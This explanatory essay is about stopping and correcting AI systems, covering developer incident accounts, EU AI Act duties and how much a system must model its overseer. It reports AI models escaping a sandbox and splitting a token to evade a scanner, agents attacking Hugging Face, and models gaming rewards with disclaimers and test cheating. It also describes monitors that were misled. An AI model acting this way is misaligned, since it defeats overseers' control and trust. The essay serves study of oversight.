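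In Holtman's and Hudson's designs, though, the agent responds to updates by a fixed rule, which it can follow without inferring anything about the people who sent them or their reasons. The harder question is whether training can put such a rule into a real AI. The supplement argues that a tendency to accept modification is unlikely to survive as an AI becomes more capable, because almost any goal gives the AI a reason to protect that goal. Hudson replies that training on the transformed reward never reinforces attempts to avoid updates. The language-model experiment doesn't settle this, because Hudson changed only the prompt and not the models' training.

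### When developers learn the lesson

Developers usually correct large AI models by stopping them, studying the records and restarting a changed version. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case. The company had built a model that could work on a problem for very long periods, and it paused internal use of the model after it got around several restrictions.

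In one incident, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted to GitHub. In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so it split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. In its recorded reasoning, the model openly described this as a way around the scanner.

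OpenAI's developers turned the recorded failures into new tests. They found that their models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so they trained the model to remember them better. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because each step of the token trick might have looked harmless on its own. When they replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account in July 2026, and did not say how long the pause lasted.

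OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already copied the model's method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

Developers can also learn too narrow a lesson. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a test of cyber capabilities that same month, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents ran with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had rebuilt its safeguards for internal use of one model, so the changes may not have covered tests of this kind.

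Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stop that left no trace in the model. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, developers noticed that it was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They discarded three days of training, went back to a copy of the model saved before the problem, and used what they had learned to change the training tasks. The restarted model had no record of the bad habit or the stop.

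The same account shows how much work this can take. By spring, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated the flagged tasks only after repairing them. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, so faulty tasks stayed in training longer.

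Even with complete records, developers may misread why a model acted as it did. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests, apparently because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted the models from points in the recorded incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

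Stopping the models could not have distinguished these two faults, because both models were doing the same thing when they needed to be stopped. The experiments could distinguish them, but they took weeks and did not find a single root cause. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed a fourth incident. Two newer models still took seriously harmful actions in about 30% of simulated versions of one incident, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

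A developer can also receive a stop with little explanation. Perez describes how the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. The government cited a way of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a classifier to block the bypass and restored worldwide access after 19 days. Like a new goal, the classifier addressed the fault that someone had named.

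Some stops no longer depend on a person's judgement. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Such a pause may mean only that the staff were busy. A model that treated the pause as a human objection would often be wrong, but a developer can look up what triggered it.

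### Separate legal duties to stop and to record

To learn from a stop, people need a record of what led up to it, which a stop button doesn't provide. The EU's AI Act requires the two separately for high-risk systems. *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing such a system can halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. *Article 12* requires that the system can automatically log events throughout its lifetime, including events that help to identify risks.

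Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a system to learn anything from being stopped. The Act assigns that work to people. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires an organisation to suspend its use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, as the Act defines it. The organisation must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. The logging duty applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

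The logging rules don't specifically require organisations to record the reason for a stop, so an organisation could keep thorough logs and still not know why somebody stopped the system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies what people must preserve afterwards or when the system may run again.

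Developers also can't learn from a stop that never happens. Perez had two language models classify reported cases of harm from AI, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept.

### Corrections stated as facts about the task

A person can sometimes correct a system without mentioning what anyone wants. Suppose an AI designs steel shelf brackets that must hold 50 kg. It calculates that a 3 mm plate is enough, but an overseer stops production and reports that a bracket bent at 40 kg.

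The report shows that the system overestimated the steel's strength. If a plate's strength grows with the square of its thickness, the plate has to be √(50/40) = 1.12 times as thick, or about 3.4 mm. The system can apply the same correction to every other bracket it makes from this steel. To make the correction, it needed a model of how steel bends but no model of the overseer, and a sensor on the test bench could have sent the same report.

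This works because the system already had the right goal and was wrong only about the steel. If its goal had been to make brackets as cheaply as possible, regardless of how much they could hold, the same report would have changed nothing. The table shows how far a task fact can correct some other errors.

| Error | Fact that the overseer could state | Does it correct the system? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot thinks an occupied aisle is empty | There is a person in aisle 4 | Yes, if it already avoids people |
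| It grips glass too tightly | This glass cracks under a grip of 20 newtons | Only if broken glass counts against it |
| It is filling a cancelled order | Order 312 is cancelled | Yes, if its goal covers only open orders |
| Its reward counts crates that nobody ordered | Nobody ordered this crate | No, because its goal doesn't depend on orders |
| It works so close to people that they feel uneasy | It passed 40 cm from a worker | No, unless someone also sets a minimum distance |

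In the last error, distance matters only because of how it makes people feel. A developer could turn it into a rule, such as "stay one metre away", which the robot could follow without knowing why it exists. But this replaces part of the robot's goal with a rule, which has the usual drawback of missing other cases. A robot that kept its distance while swinging a heavy load over people's heads would alarm them just as much.

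A system with the wrong goal may also use facts about the task against the people who supply them. A bracket-design system whose only goal was to pass the load test could respond to the report by strengthening only the spot where the test applies force. Hudson's language models also had the goal of passing tests, and they usually cheated.

Stating facts is also a poor way to set limits. Before the break-ins that Anthropic reported in July, the models were told that they had no internet access, which was false because of a mistake in the setup. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a system finds a way online, the factual statement is wrong, and the system may reason that whatever it has reached can't be the real internet. The instruction still applies. It does give the system some information about what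 people want, but the system doesn't have to infer it.

### How much a system must know about its overseer

Learning from a stop doesn't always require a detailed model of the overseer. A designer can attach a penalty to each stop, train a program to predict stops, or have the system infer what the overseer wants. These methods differ in how much they represent about the overseer, and this affects how the system behaves in situations where nobody has stopped it before.

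Suppose a supervisor objects to the robot carrying glass quickly. She can see the front aisle but not the back one. She stops 80% of the trips that she objects to and can see. Accidental presses and other causes stop 5% of all other trips. The robot has often carried glass quickly along both aisles.

A penalty teaches the robot that carrying glass fast through the front aisle loses reward. The robot learns nothing similar about the back aisle, so it takes the glass that way, still at full speed. It registers the supervisor's objection only as lost reward and learns nothing about her. Penalties can still teach a useful skill. Luo and colleagues' robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole from penalties for takeovers, with no model of the person who took over.

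A program that predicts stops, such as the Blocker in the Atari experiments, learns when the supervisor presses the button but not why. After enough trips, it would correctly predict an 80% chance of a stop in the front aisle and 5% in the back. If it blocks every trip with more than a 50% chance of a stop, it makes the front aisle safe but lets the robot rush through the back one, where the supervisor rarely presses the button because she can't see what the robot is doing.

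To protect the glass in both aisles, the robot has to infer what she wants. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that she objects to fast trips with glass. After she stops it once in the front aisle, its belief rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.025) = 94%, and the conclusion also applies in the back aisle. But the robot has to know that she can't see the back aisle. If it assumes that she sees everything, two uninterrupted trips there would lower its belief from 94% to about 41%.

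| Method | What it represents about the overseer | What it can apply to new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each stop | Nothing directly | A habit of avoiding situations like those that led to stops |
| Program that predicts stops | When she presses the button | A forecast for situations that resemble recorded ones |
| Inference about goals | What she wants, what she can see and how reliably she presses | A judgement about any action that affects what she wants, even if she could never have stopped it |

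A penalty and a prediction program can both change how the robot behaves later without changing its beliefs about what people want, so a stop can correct a system and still be uninformative. Both the reach of the correction and the damage a mistaken representation can do depend on how much the system represents about the overseer. Engineers can check a prediction program directly by comparing its forecasts with the next hundred presses, but they have no equally direct way to check a belief about what the overseer wants.

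Engineers can also keep the prediction program outside the system it watches. Anthropic did this after the July incidents, with a classifier that detects attempts to escape from a test environment. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, so the model being tested doesn't need to represent its overseers. The separation is harder to maintain in training, because a model that lost reward whenever the classifier intervened could learn to avoid detection. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training and modified it so that it wouldn't create that incentive.

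A separate program can still be misled if it relies on the system's own account of what it is doing. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitors concluded that its actions were doing no real harm.
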